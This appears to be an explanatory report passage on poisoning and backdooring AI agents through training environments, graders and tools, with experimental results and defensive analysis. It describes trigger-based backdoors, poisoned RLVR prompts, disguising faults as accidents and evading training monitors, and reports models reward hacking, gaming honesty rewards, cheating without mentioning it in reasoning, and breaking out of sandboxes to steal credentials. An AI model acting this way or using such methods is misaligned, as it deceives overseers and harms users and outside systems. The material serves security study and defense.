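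|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | No memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | Memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | No memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | Memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | No memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | Memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

Liu and colleagues also tested DQN, for a total of twelve combinations. Returns fell by more than 80% in three of them, and by more than 90% in only one, Boxing with memory and PPO. These drops occurred only when the later opponent spent 30% of its time steps on trigger moves. When it spent 10%, the largest drop was about half. An opponent that stands still for nearly a third of the game might also look odd to anyone watching.

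The 3% figure is the probability, at each step of normal play, that the opponent will begin a trigger sequence. The opponent waits about 33 steps on average, then spends four steps on the trigger and up to four watching the response. Trigger moves would then make up roughly a tenth of the steps, not counting the opponent's deliberate losing.

Stealth is the weaker side of this attack. In Pong with PPO and no memory, the agent's return without any triggers was 18.9 after clean training. It stayed at 18.8 when the opponent started triggers with a probability of 1% in training, but only a third of the triggers worked. At 3% the return was 15.3, and at 5% it was 12.2, with 55.4% of triggers working. The return fell because the agent had practised too often against an opponent that was giving points away. In Simple Push, a continuous-control game, the return fell further, from −24.4 to −42.7 at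 3%.

Liu and colleagues consider the attack hard to notice during training. To support this, they compare statistics including the loss, the reward and the length of the games, which were mostly similar with and without the attack at a probability of 1%. In Surround, though, training games lasted 48% longer under attack (1,837 steps instead of 1,241). A developer who had trained against a clean opponent before could have noticed this, but one who had only used the downloaded opponent would have had nothing to compare it with.

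Liu and colleagues used a separate network to choose the best moments for the triggers, so that the attack would need fewer of them. The agent responded to more than 80% of the triggers during training, but in later tests it responded to only 12 to 26% of randomly timed ones, and its performance hardly suffered. The network had chosen moments when the attacker's desired response did no harm to the agent's performance, so the agent had learned to respond only at such moments. To get an agent that also responds when doing so hurts its performance, the attacker has to reward it for responding at those moments during training.

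Further training against honest opponents weakened the backdoor slowly. In Surround, 128,000 extra steps lowered the share of successful triggers from 83.2% to 69.5%. The likely reason is the same as for poisoned starting models.

The opponent has to keep track of its own score and switch between behaviours, which Liu and colleagues could not do inside an ordinary neural network. The attack therefore needs program code around the network, and it would not work against a developer who downloaded only the weights. Developers may not find that code suspicious, though, since many downloadable opponents come with some code anyway.

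### From control policies to language-model agents

None of these experiments involved a language model. The basic mechanism does not depend on the type of network, since any agent that learns to increase its reward will learn to obey a trigger if obeying is rewarded. But small control policies differ from a system like the shop assistant in several ways that could determine whether the attacks work.

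Exploration is probably the biggest obstacle, because an agent can only be rewarded for something it has tried. An Atari agent has at most 18 joystick moves, so even a random player will soon try the target action. The shop assistant would have to write a complete tool call containing the attacker's address, which it would practically never do by chance. With the group-based training described earlier, where eight runs attempt each task, an action that occurs in one run in 10,000 would appear in about one group in 1,250. Rathbun and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem. Robot control has more possible actions than an Atari game, and they think this is why some of their robot tasks needed more dazed steps. They helped those agents by making the dazed period shorter the closer an action was to the target. It is not obvious what would count as close for a tool call.

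Backdoors of this kind would therefore be more plausible for actions that the assistant already takes occasionally, such as changing an order without asking the customer to confirm or granting a refund that the policy forbids, because the attacker can reinforce them. An attacker could also make a rare action common by placing an instruction in a page or a tool's output that leads the agent to try it, as in the attack on trace collection.

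Once the target action occurs, the training rule could amplify it quickly. Suppose an altered tool server lets a run succeed only if the agent has taken the target action. If one run in a group of eight does so, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that run gets a normalised advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A real attacker would have to make the tool's effect on success weaker, because a tool that usually fails would attract attention, and a weaker effect would need many more groups to have the same influence.

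The simulated customer, itself a language model, is the shop assistant's closest equivalent to a practice partner. If the customer willingly provided an order number after the assistant behaved in a certain way, and otherwise became confused or gave up, it would affect the reward without any change to the grader. Each message would be one a real customer might write. Liu and colleagues' opponent needed extra code to switch between behaviours, but a language model could follow such a rule from its written instructions, so those instructions should get the same scrutiny as program code. The closest experiment used a treacherous teammate in a volleyball game, where 41.7% of triggers worked at a starting probability of 3%.

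Memory might make language models more vulnerable. In every game, Liu and colleagues' agents with memory learned the backdoor better than those without, which the researchers attribute to the delay between the desired response and the points that follow it. A language model has the whole conversation in its context. But it also begins training knowing a great deal about how shops and customers behave, while the game-playing agents started from nothing. That knowledge could make it slower to accept a strange rule, or could let it work out the rule from a few examples. The fine-tuning experiments, in which roughly 100 altered traces were enough, suggest that a language model can learn a trigger quickly, but the data in those experiments already contained the malicious action.

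The scale of training is also hard to compare between MuJoCo agents and language-model agents. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Daze used about 20,000 triggered steps for each MuJoCo agent, out of two million training steps. Each step costs far more for a language-model agent, and few developers could afford the millions of steps needed to include tens of thousands of triggered ones at that rate.

An attacker targeting a language-model agent may have an easier job in one respect than the author of a robot simulator. A company that sells environments for language-model agents may also write the grader, which lets it decide directly what earns a reward.

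## Tasks and graders in the reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks that a program can grade. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as optimising a model against checkers that look at outcomes, in fields such as mathematics and coding. Nobody rates the answers by hand. A program compares each answer with a stored correct one, or runs tests on it:

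> reward = f(a, a\*)

Here a is the model's answer, a\* is the reference answer or set of tests, and f is the grader. The model attempts each task several times, and the update favours those attempts that scored above their group's average, as in the customer-service training described earlier.

### What a supplier could alter

Suppose the shop also wants a coding agent and buys a task in which the agent must repair a program that miscalculates refunds. The task includes a written request, a container with the faulty program, a set of tests, and perhaps a simulated colleague who answers questions. Whoever wrote these parts could use any of them to reward unwanted behaviour.

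The task text and the reference answer determine what counts as success. For the customer-service assistant, a supplier could write tasks whose expected final database can be reached only by skipping a confirmation that the shop's policy requires. The grader would then reward breaking the policy even though it was working correctly.

The starting files are everything in the container when a run begins. If they include a copy of the expected output, or tests that the agent can edit, the agent can pass without repairing anything. A supplier who left such files only in projects with a particular feature would reward the shortcut only in those projects, so the feature would work like a trigger.

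The grader gives an attacker the most control, but a careful customer would read it first. A simulated colleague could affect the reward indirectly, like the simulated customer discussed earlier.

### A working grader and 200 altered prompts

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by adding prompts to the training set, without changing the grader. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

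Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem, such as a sum, with a harmful request. The trigger is a long set of rules with worked examples. The rules require a reply to stop if it refuses the harmful request, and to go on to solve the problem if it complies. The grader checks only the answer to the problem, so it gives 1 to a compliant reply with the right answer and 0 to a refusal, which contains no answer.

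A model that always refused would earn 0 on every attempt and learn nothing. But Guo and colleagues observed that safety training makes harmful answers rare without removing them, so they still appear with enough sampling. If a model complies once in 20 attempts, about a third of groups of eight will contain at least one compliant reply. The update strongly favours a lone compliant reply with the right answer, as in the earlier example of the altered tool server. Compliance then becomes more common, so more groups contain a mixture and the model learns faster. This is one way around the exploration problem that simulator attacks face with language models.

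Guo and colleagues used about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks, and added 200 poisoned prompts to each set. That is about 2.4% of the mathematics set, 1.5% of the science set and 2.0% of the programming set, although they write "less than 2%" in their summary. The table shows the results for mathematics. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answered when the trigger was present.

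| Model | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training | Maths score, clean training | Maths score, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

Science and programming gave similar results. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of the cleanly trained models' in all fifteen combinations of model and task, so a standard safety test would not have distinguished them.

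In calculating attack success rates, Guo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of eight attempts produced a harmful answer, so an attacker who asks once would succeed less often. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they also report a mean harmfulness score, which rose from 0.05 to 0.35. They state in their summary that the trigger degrades safety by 73% on average. Averaging the table's results for mathematics, science and programming gives a rise in attack success rate from about 14% in the original models to 69%, or 55 percentage points.

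The trigger is also partly a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Before any poisoned training, adding the trigger to the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, raised the jailbreak success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model from 2% to 18%. After the poisoned training, the rate with the trigger was 59%, so most of the effect came from the training.

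The attack needed a roughly constant number of altered examples, as in the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues. The choice of examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. Guo and colleagues tested candidate prompts on other open models, kept those that produced replies both harmful and correct, and favoured prompts whose results varied between attempts. Without the check for harmful and correct replies, attack success on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 64.5% to 32.8%, so an attacker who wrote 200 prompts without testing them would do much worse.

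### Defences against the altered prompts

Guo and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning backdoor with one made by supervised fine-tuning, using the smallest Qwen model. Fifty fine-tuning examples matched the attack success of 200 reinforcement learning prompts. But the reinforcement learning backdoor carried over better to harmful agent tasks and malicious coding, where it succeeded 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a backdoor fine-tuned on 200 examples.

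They then tried four defences on both models:

| Defence | Fine-tuned backdoor (200 examples) | Reinforcement learning backdoor (200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Optimised safety text added to the prompt | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Written reminder to refuse harmful requests | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| Checking the output against a second model as it appears | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| Short retraining on clean examples for internal consistency | 23.5% | 61.0% |

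Guo and colleagues think that reinforcement learning changes the model's decisions more deeply, whereas fine-tuning creates a surface association that defences can find. The comparison may favour their attack, though. According to their appendix, they trained on the poisoned data alone, but an attacker using fine-tuning would normally include clean examples. Leaving them out may explain why safety without the trigger fell by 8.1 points in the fine-tuned model and by only 1.5 in the model trained with reinforcement learning.

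All four defences act on the finished model or its prompts. None involves reading the training prompts, which is the simplest defence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long trigger is easier to detect than the short ones used in fine-tuning attacks. The poisoned prompts also contain harmful requests, which look out of place among mathematics problems. A person who read 100 random prompts from the mixed mathematics set would have a more than 90% chance of seeing at least one poisoned prompt.

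So far the method plants only a general willingness to answer harmful requests, and Guo and colleagues describe it as impractical for tasks such as classification. They did not try to make a model produce a particular tool call in the middle of a long conversation, which a backdoor in the shop's assistant would have to do. The design of the reward may still carry over. A grader that nobody has tampered with can train a model towards harm if the task requires the harmful step for success.

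### Faulty environments at Anthropic

A company that trains a model on thousands of environments will accidentally include some defective ones. These defects are the best available evidence of what a large production model can learn from its environments, because nobody has published a deliberate attack at that scale.

The most common concern is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic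 restarted from an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. During a freeze on changes in April, it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration, so they would not all have taught the model to cheat. Anthropic does not say what share of the training runs came from the flagged environments.

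Automatic checks had flagged some of the faulty environments earlier, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in training. Anthropic noticed only late in training that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to reward hack.

Anthropic reports that environments where models can cheat, and those they cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. The group calculation may explain the effect of the impossible environments. Suppose one of eight attempts passes by cheating. If four honest attempts also pass, the cheat gets an advantage of +0.77, the same as each honest success. If the task is broken and no honest attempt can pass, the cheat gets +2.65, more than three times as much, and every honest attempt gets a negative advantage.

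### Graders that could read private reasoning

Another fault at Anthropic affected what graders could see. Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to leave out whatever a grader would dislike, so Anthropic tries to keep the chain of thought away from graders.

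In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected environments involved computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much it changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

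Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed the episode in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). The post describes two earlier exposures. One was a separate technical error that affected under 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and the other, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities within Anthropic. Redwood guesses that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

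In a passage it labels as speculation, the post argues that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the large error. The arithmetic supports this, since a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include a faulty example if 8% of examples are faulty. If 0.01% are faulty, the chance is about 1%. The post also suggests automating the test by changing only the reasoning in a recorded run and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that somebody could have noticed the large error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken about two weeks to set up.

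This large, simple error lasted through three models, which suggests that small, deliberate ones could be hard to detect. However, Anthropic apparently had nobody looking for this particular error, and it had a much better chance of finding faults that changed the model's behaviour in ways its monitoring already covered.

### Loopholes built for an experiment

When a loophole appears by accident in a company's training, many factors are uncontrolled. For *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, researchers built four small environments called "vulnerability games", each with one deliberate loophole, and trained language models in them without telling the models about it.

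In one game, the model could earn reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. In another, it could copy text to raise its score on an automatic measure of quality. In a third, it graded its own answers and could overstate their correctness. In the fourth, it could change a score field that the environment had left exposed.

The models often learned to exploit the loopholes. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains that in the self-grading and test-recognition games, the models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded, and then used it more and more. With the automatic quality measure, training rewarded the shortcut from the start. Ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved while the exploit spread.

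The test-recognition game produced something close to a backdoor, because the model's behaviour depended on a cue in its observations and the unsafe behaviour did not appear during tests. The cue came from the environment's design, and the researchers did not have to write any examples of the unsafe behaviour.

Exploits transferred to new tasks only in limited ways, but they passed from a capable teacher to student models through supervised fine-tuning. A developer who uses one model's successful runs to train the next could therefore pass on an exploit even after repairing the environment that caused it. In several cases, exploits lasted longer when a model had learned them by reinforcement learning than when it had copied them from a teacher.

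A model trained with a faulty grader does not always learn to exploit it. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit these graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. A supplier who left an opening in an environment and waited for the model to find it would therefore get very different results depending on which model the customer trained.

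### Does cheating spread to other misconduct?

Training on faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat on similar tasks. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes the model behave worse in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. If it does, a supplier of faulty environments could do a lot of damage without targeting any particular behaviour.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in the company's production coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Other laboratories could not check this directly because they had neither the environments nor Claude's weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families.

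Researchers trained the models on programming problems with three exploitable faults, which they described to the models in one of two ways. For some models, the prompt described the faults and included an instruction not to use them. Others were first trained on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the faults.

With the description in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. With the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The wider misconduct was much less consistent. Among the models trained on documents, the highest misalignment score, averaged over six tests, was 12.8%. Nearly all of it came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. A second run of the same model scored 39% on that test. For two models, the invented documents raised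 the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so the cheating cannot have caused all of their misalignment. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined both ways of describing the faults, the largest GPT-OSS model's score fell.

They also found that some models cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. This happened more often when training strongly penalized moving away from the starting model. A developer who reads the reasoning to find cheating would miss these cases.

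*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the original finding more clearly. Misalignment rose when models started to reward hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. It also stayed low when the training prompts described hacking as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. This suggests that part of the harm comes from how the model interprets the cheating. A model that believes it is breaking a rule may learn to break rules in general.

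In the largest experiment, also from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked outside infrastructure after describing it as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. But in tests with no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned.

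This result is narrower than the 2025 one. The model had learned to pursue a high score by almost any means, and it misbehaved only when there was a score to pursue. OpenAI calls this behaviour reward-seeking, and reports that several frontier models reason during training about what their grader will reward, without being prompted to. Reward-seeking depends on the situation, as a backdoor does, and Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect with normal tests of a model's behaviour. However, anyone who sets the model a scored task can bring it out, so a saboteur would have no special control over it.

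All 80 environments were faulty, whereas faulty ones were a minority in Anthropic's ordinary training. The experiment therefore shows what concentrated exposure to faulty environments can do, but not how much a few of them would change a model trained mostly on good ones.

Anthropic hypothesizes that its own flawed environments contributed to incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests. One problem in these incidents was the models' biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. Anthropic later looked for the origin of this bias and found no single cause. The bias appeared in some training runs but did not increase as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

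Anthropic had also suspected rewards in an earlier case, in which some Claude models misbehaved in simulated agent tasks. *Teaching Claude why* gives two possible explanations, either misaligned rewards or behaviour already present after pre-training that later training had failed to discourage. Anthropic now believes that the second was largely responsible. Environments are therefore only one of several possible causes of a model's bad behaviour.

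### Could a saboteur disguise a fault as an accident?

A saboteur could, in principle, disguise a fault as one of these accidents, such as a test that the agent can edit, an incorrect reference answer or a task with no honest solution. Anthropic's experience shows that such accidents are common enough to hide a deliberate fault. Nobody appears to have tested this by getting a disguised fault through a production team's review and then measuring whether the finished agent did what the saboteur wanted.

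The closest evidence is Anthropic's test of its own monitoring, described in the risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The monitoring checks training runs for reward hacking. It detected about 90% of the hacks the team tried, each often enough to count as a severe issue. The hacks it missed included some that completed only the graded part of a task, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it.

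The team then had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts of detected hacks to make them look innocent. After a single rewrite, all still reached the threshold for a severe issue. After up to ten rounds, with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% fell below it. Anthropic considers the longer version unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models against the monitor. That objection is fair for a model that cheats on its own, but an outside saboteur might spend weeks preparing an environment to get past a similar monitor, although without seeing the real one's reasoning.

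The test also involved disguising records of cheating after the cheating had happened. A saboteur who supplies environments would have a harder task, because the saboteur does not write the transcript. They would have to design a task in which the customer's own model cheats and the transcript still looks innocent.

An accidental fault in a task or grader usually teaches the model something crude, such as editing the tests, which it then does often enough for somebody to notice. A saboteur who wants a shop's AI assistant to leak data in response to a trigger has to reward that precise action only when the trigger is present. The more specific this condition is, the harder it is to explain as a mistake if anyone reads the code. A vaguer fault is easier to excuse but gives the saboteur less control over the result.

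Some saboteurs might settle for less control. A supplier who wanted to harm a competitor, or make its models unreliable in general, could deliver many exploitable environments. The customer would probably find some of them, repair them as ordinary defects and keep buying from the same supplier.

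## How a poisoned environment differs from a poisoned dataset

A developer can delete malicious traces from a purchased file. If the developer's own teacher recorded the traces while using a compromised tool, the developer can delete those too, but the tool will cause more in the next round of collection. The difference comes from which parts of a trace each attacker can set in advance.

### What the attacker controls

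Let oᵢ be everything in the agent's context at step i. The probability that a policy π produces a particular trace is then

> P(trace) = P(o₁) × π(a₁ | o₁) × T(o₁, a₁, o₂) × π(a₂ | o₂) × T(o₂, a₂, o₃) × …

The environment determines the opening observation and every T. Whichever agent is acting determines every π.

An attacker who poisons a dataset writes complete traces, including the actions. Fine-tuning makes each recorded action more likely, even one no agent would have chosen. An attacker who poisons an environment instead changes T or the opening observation. This can make the observation o† appear, but the malicious action a† enters the data only if the acting agent chooses it. An attacker who also controls the grader can reward a† but still cannot insert it into the data.

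In trace collection, the acting agent is a teacher whose weights stay fixed, while in reinforcement learning it is the learner, which changes with every update. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes how this creates a loop. The current policy πₖ produces the data for round k, and the update turns πₖ into πₖ₊₁, which produces the data for the next round. An attacker who changes the policy in one round therefore also changes the data in later rounds. In supervised learning, the attacker can usually plan all of the poison before training starts, because the whole dataset already exists.

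### The same backdoor by two routes

Suppose an attacker wants the shop's assistant to send a customer's details to an outside server whenever a certain harmless passage appears.

The attacker could alter 100 of the 4,000 traces it sells the shop, about as many as Boisvert and colleagues needed. In each altered trace, the attacker adds the passage to a customer's record and inserts a call that sends the details away. Before the shop sees the file, the attacker can reread it or fine-tune a small model on it to check that the backdoor works.

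Editing can leave mistakes, though. In a shortened sample trace that Boisvert and colleagues print, the agent looks up a customer named Mei Patel, the tool returns Yusuf Rossi's record, and the agent then sends Mei Patel's details. The mismatch may only come from how they prepared the illustration, but a program that compared each lookup with its result would flag such a trace.

Alternatively, the shop records its own traces, and the attacker runs the third-party compliance-logging tool that the teacher uses. The attacker adds the passage and an instruction to the tool's output. If the teacher follows the instruction, it copies the right customer's details from the record it just read, so the names match. But the attacker cannot choose the customers, correct a clumsy trace, or see which runs the shop keeps.

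| | Bought traces | Compromised tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker writes | Observations and actions | Part of some observations |
| Who chooses the malicious action | The attacker | The shop's teacher |
| Number of malicious traces | The attacker sets it | Depends on how often the teacher meets and obeys the instruction |
| What the shop can examine | The file | The recorded traces, and the tool's answers |
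| Next round of collection | Clean, unless the shop buys from the same seller | Poisoned again while the tool stays altered |
| Trying out other actions | Impossible with the file alone | Possible |

### Inspecting something that has no fixed length

One person could read 4,000 conversations in about 17 weeks at ten minutes each, but nobody could read everything an environment might return, because its output depends on what the agent does. The shop's fifteen tools allow more than 500 billion sequences of ten calls, even ignoring differences in their arguments.

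Training data is even harder to inspect when the agent is a robot. Rathbun and colleagues point out that developers often run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, which makes the results hard to scan even with software. Their own Pac-Man agent trained for 40 million steps.

An environment's code may be much shorter than the data it generates. The Daze attack, for example, fits into a wrapper with three branches, for normal, triggered and dazed states. A developer who reads a simulator's source code can look for such a wrapper, although an attacker could hide it among legitimate features. The developer cannot inspect a remote tool or somebody else's website this way. The lack of a finite dataset to inspect is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the environment runs on a computer that the developer does not control.

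### Behaviour that depends on the policy, the date or the visitor

A dataset contains the same traces whoever opens it, but an environment can respond differently to different agents. In Daze, the simulator interferes for longer when the agent's action is further from the target. Rathbun and colleagues report that the share of dazed steps generally falls during training as the agent learns to obey the trigger, so a developer who checked only the end of the training record would see less interference than occurred at the start.

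A tool's output can also depend on who calls it or when. The library in NVIDIA's test of Codex checked whether it was running in a Codex container and behaved normally elsewhere. Someone who controls a website could similarly show altered pages only to visitors that look like automated browsers, or only during the weeks when a developer is known to collect traces. Boisvert and colleagues do not report testing such pages, so how well the pages would work against a real collection pipeline is unknown.

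Such conditions hide the attack from a later inspection of the environment, but they don't remove what the agent has already seen. If the shop stores complete observations, the attacker's instruction stays in the traces after the tool returns to normal. The teacher may also never trigger a condition that is too narrow.

### Deleting old data

If the compromised tool produces 200 malicious traces a month, deleting January's traces won't stop it from producing more in February. In reinforcement learning, there may be no stored data to delete. Sun and colleagues note that most algorithms that directly adjust a policy learn only from data the current policy has just produced. By the time a developer notices a problem, the program may have discarded the runs that caused it, but their effect remains in the weights.

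The developer therefore has to repair the environment and also decide what to do about the model, because continuing to train it in the repaired environment may not be enough. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies software-engineering agents that start from a model with a backdoor and then go through harmless fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It identifies two things that may help a backdoor survive the fine-tuning, which are its initial strength and its compatibility with the changes that ordinary training makes to the weights. If those changes happen to weaken the backdoor, it fades sooner.

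Zhan and colleagues also built PersistBD, a method that refines a backdoored model before release so that the backdoor lasts longer. This suits an attacker who supplies the starting model. An attacker who controls only an environment cannot use it, because they never have the weights. They also do not need a lasting backdoor until the developer repairs the environment, because each training run there trains the backdoor into the model again.

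### Missing baselines

Many methods for finding poison compare suspect data with data known to be clean. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes De-Pois, which trains a second model on clean samples and uses it to identify poisoned ones. A buyer of traces could find clean samples by hand. If 2.5% of the conversations contain poison, the rest are entirely clean, and a careful reader could approve a few hundred.

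Clean and poisoned output from an altered simulator is harder to separate. If a trigger appears at each step with a probability of 1%, a 1,000-step run will contain about ten triggers on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.004%. Almost every run is therefore affected, although most of its steps are normal.

Random behaviour is also a normal part of robot training. Developers vary the lighting, add noise to the sensors and disturb the robot's actions so that it can cope with the real world. Rathbun and colleagues compare Daze's marked images with those from a faulty depth camera, which can report zero distance for part of the view when it sees a bright object. An attacker could include the trigger among realistic disturbances like these.

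The difference is smaller for the shop. A buyer of poisoned traces also lacks a cleanly trained agent to compare with, and a developer with a suspicious tool can often replace it with a simple in-house version. Replacing a physics engine takes far more work, and the two engines would also differ in many harmless ways.

### Selection for successful runs

A filter that keeps only successful runs does not change the plan of an attacker who sells traces, because the attacker can write every malicious trace as a success. In a poisoned environment, the filter can change the proportion of malicious runs. With q again as the share of affected runs in which the teacher obeys, k₁ the share of those that pass the filter, and k₂ the share of the resisting runs that pass,

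> malicious share after filtering = q × k₁ / (q × k₁ + (1 − q) × k₂)

In the earlier example, where suspicious teachers gave up and the share rose from 10% to 25%, k₁ is larger than k₂. The share can also fall. If obeying distracts the teacher, so that 40% of the obeying runs pass compared with 80% of the others, a share of 10% falls to 5%. Selection helps the attacker only when the malicious action makes success more likely.

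An attacker can arrange this more directly in reinforcement learning because the training update itself favours successful runs. Daze makes success harder after the agent disobeys, and Liu and colleagues' game opponent gives away points after the agent obeys. Changing the filter would not affect either attack.

### What the attacker gives up

An attacker who gains these advantages can no longer choose each training example. Sun and colleagues list three difficulties in poisoning reinforcement learning during training. The future data does not exist yet. One action affects everything that follows, so a change that looks useful now may backfire. And the attacker may not know the environment's rules.

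They illustrate the second difficulty with an attacker who wants to lower an agent's total reward. At one state, action a₁ gives a lower reward than a₀, so the attacker steers the agent towards a₁. But several steps later a₁ leads to a state with a much higher reward, and the agent's total reward increases.

Sun and colleagues built an attack that works around these problems. It can interfere in only a limited number of rounds and change only a limited amount in each, so it estimates how easily the current policy can be pushed off course and interferes when the policy is most vulnerable. In their experiments, it stopped agents from learning good policies or steered them towards a policy the attacker chose. However, this attacker reads and edits the records passed between the environment and the learner, which a tool's author usually cannot do.

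A malicious simulator has to act while the agent is training, without knowing what will happen next. Rathbun and colleagues say this is why attacks such as SleeperNets edit completed records instead. Daze avoids this problem by using a penalty that works in nearly every task.

The agent must also encounter the trigger during training. A seller of traces can guarantee this by writing the trigger into them. A simulator's developer can insert it at any step, but someone who alters only a tool's answers needs the teacher to call that tool.

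### What a defender can do with an environment

A trace records what happened after one action, but not what would have happened after a different one. In a working environment, a defender can repeat the same situation, change only the action, and compare the results.

A tester could look for Daze in a simulator by sending the robot the same command at every step and checking whether it moves accordingly. At a trigger rate of 1%, a test of 500 steps has a 99% chance of encountering at least one trigger, and almost any command except the target action will then cause random movement. If the simulator also adds random disturbances legitimately, the tester has to check whether they depend on the preceding action, because disturbances that follow every action except one would be very suspicious.

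The shop can test its compliance tool by calling it with invented customers and reading the answers. An attacker might try to avoid detection by adding the instruction to only one answer in 1,000, and a test of 1,000 calls would then have a 37% chance of missing it. But if each run calls the tool once, 4,000 runs would contain only about four instructions, and the attacker needs roughly 100 malicious traces. Even if the teacher always obeys, the attacker must put the instruction in at least 2.5% of answers to get 100 traces, and a test of 200 calls would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the teacher obeys less often, the attacker must use the instruction more often, which makes it easier to find.

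The calculation fails if the tool can distinguish the test from real collection. Test calls therefore need to come from the same machines and accounts as real ones, use realistic customers, and continue while collection is running.

### Cases between the two

A developer who saves the runs from a poisoned environment creates a poisoned dataset. The developer can then search the saved runs, but a model trained on a copy of them can acquire the backdoor without using the environment, even after the environment has been repaired.

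Poisoning a dataset can be mathematically equivalent to poisoning an environment. Some learners use recorded data to estimate how an environment works, then calculate the best policy for that estimate. Suppose the shop has 100 records in which the assistant asked for confirmation, and the customer went ahead with the order in 90 of them. If an attacker changes 45 of those successes into failures, the learner estimates a success rate of 45% instead of 90%. It would reach the same estimate from accurate records of an environment whose success rate had changed to 45%. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* notes that its results on altered environments also apply to learners of this kind.

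Poisoned data can also create a poisoned environment. A world model is a network that learns to predict what an environment will do next, and an agent can use its predictions for planning or practice. Altering the network's training data can change these predictions without touching the real environment. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can influence the data but not the learning algorithm. It describes gradient matching, in which the attacker chooses data that changes the weights in nearly the same way as training towards the attacker's goal would. The language model that simulates tools in some shop-assistant pipelines could be similarly vulnerable if a developer fine-tuned it on altered logs.

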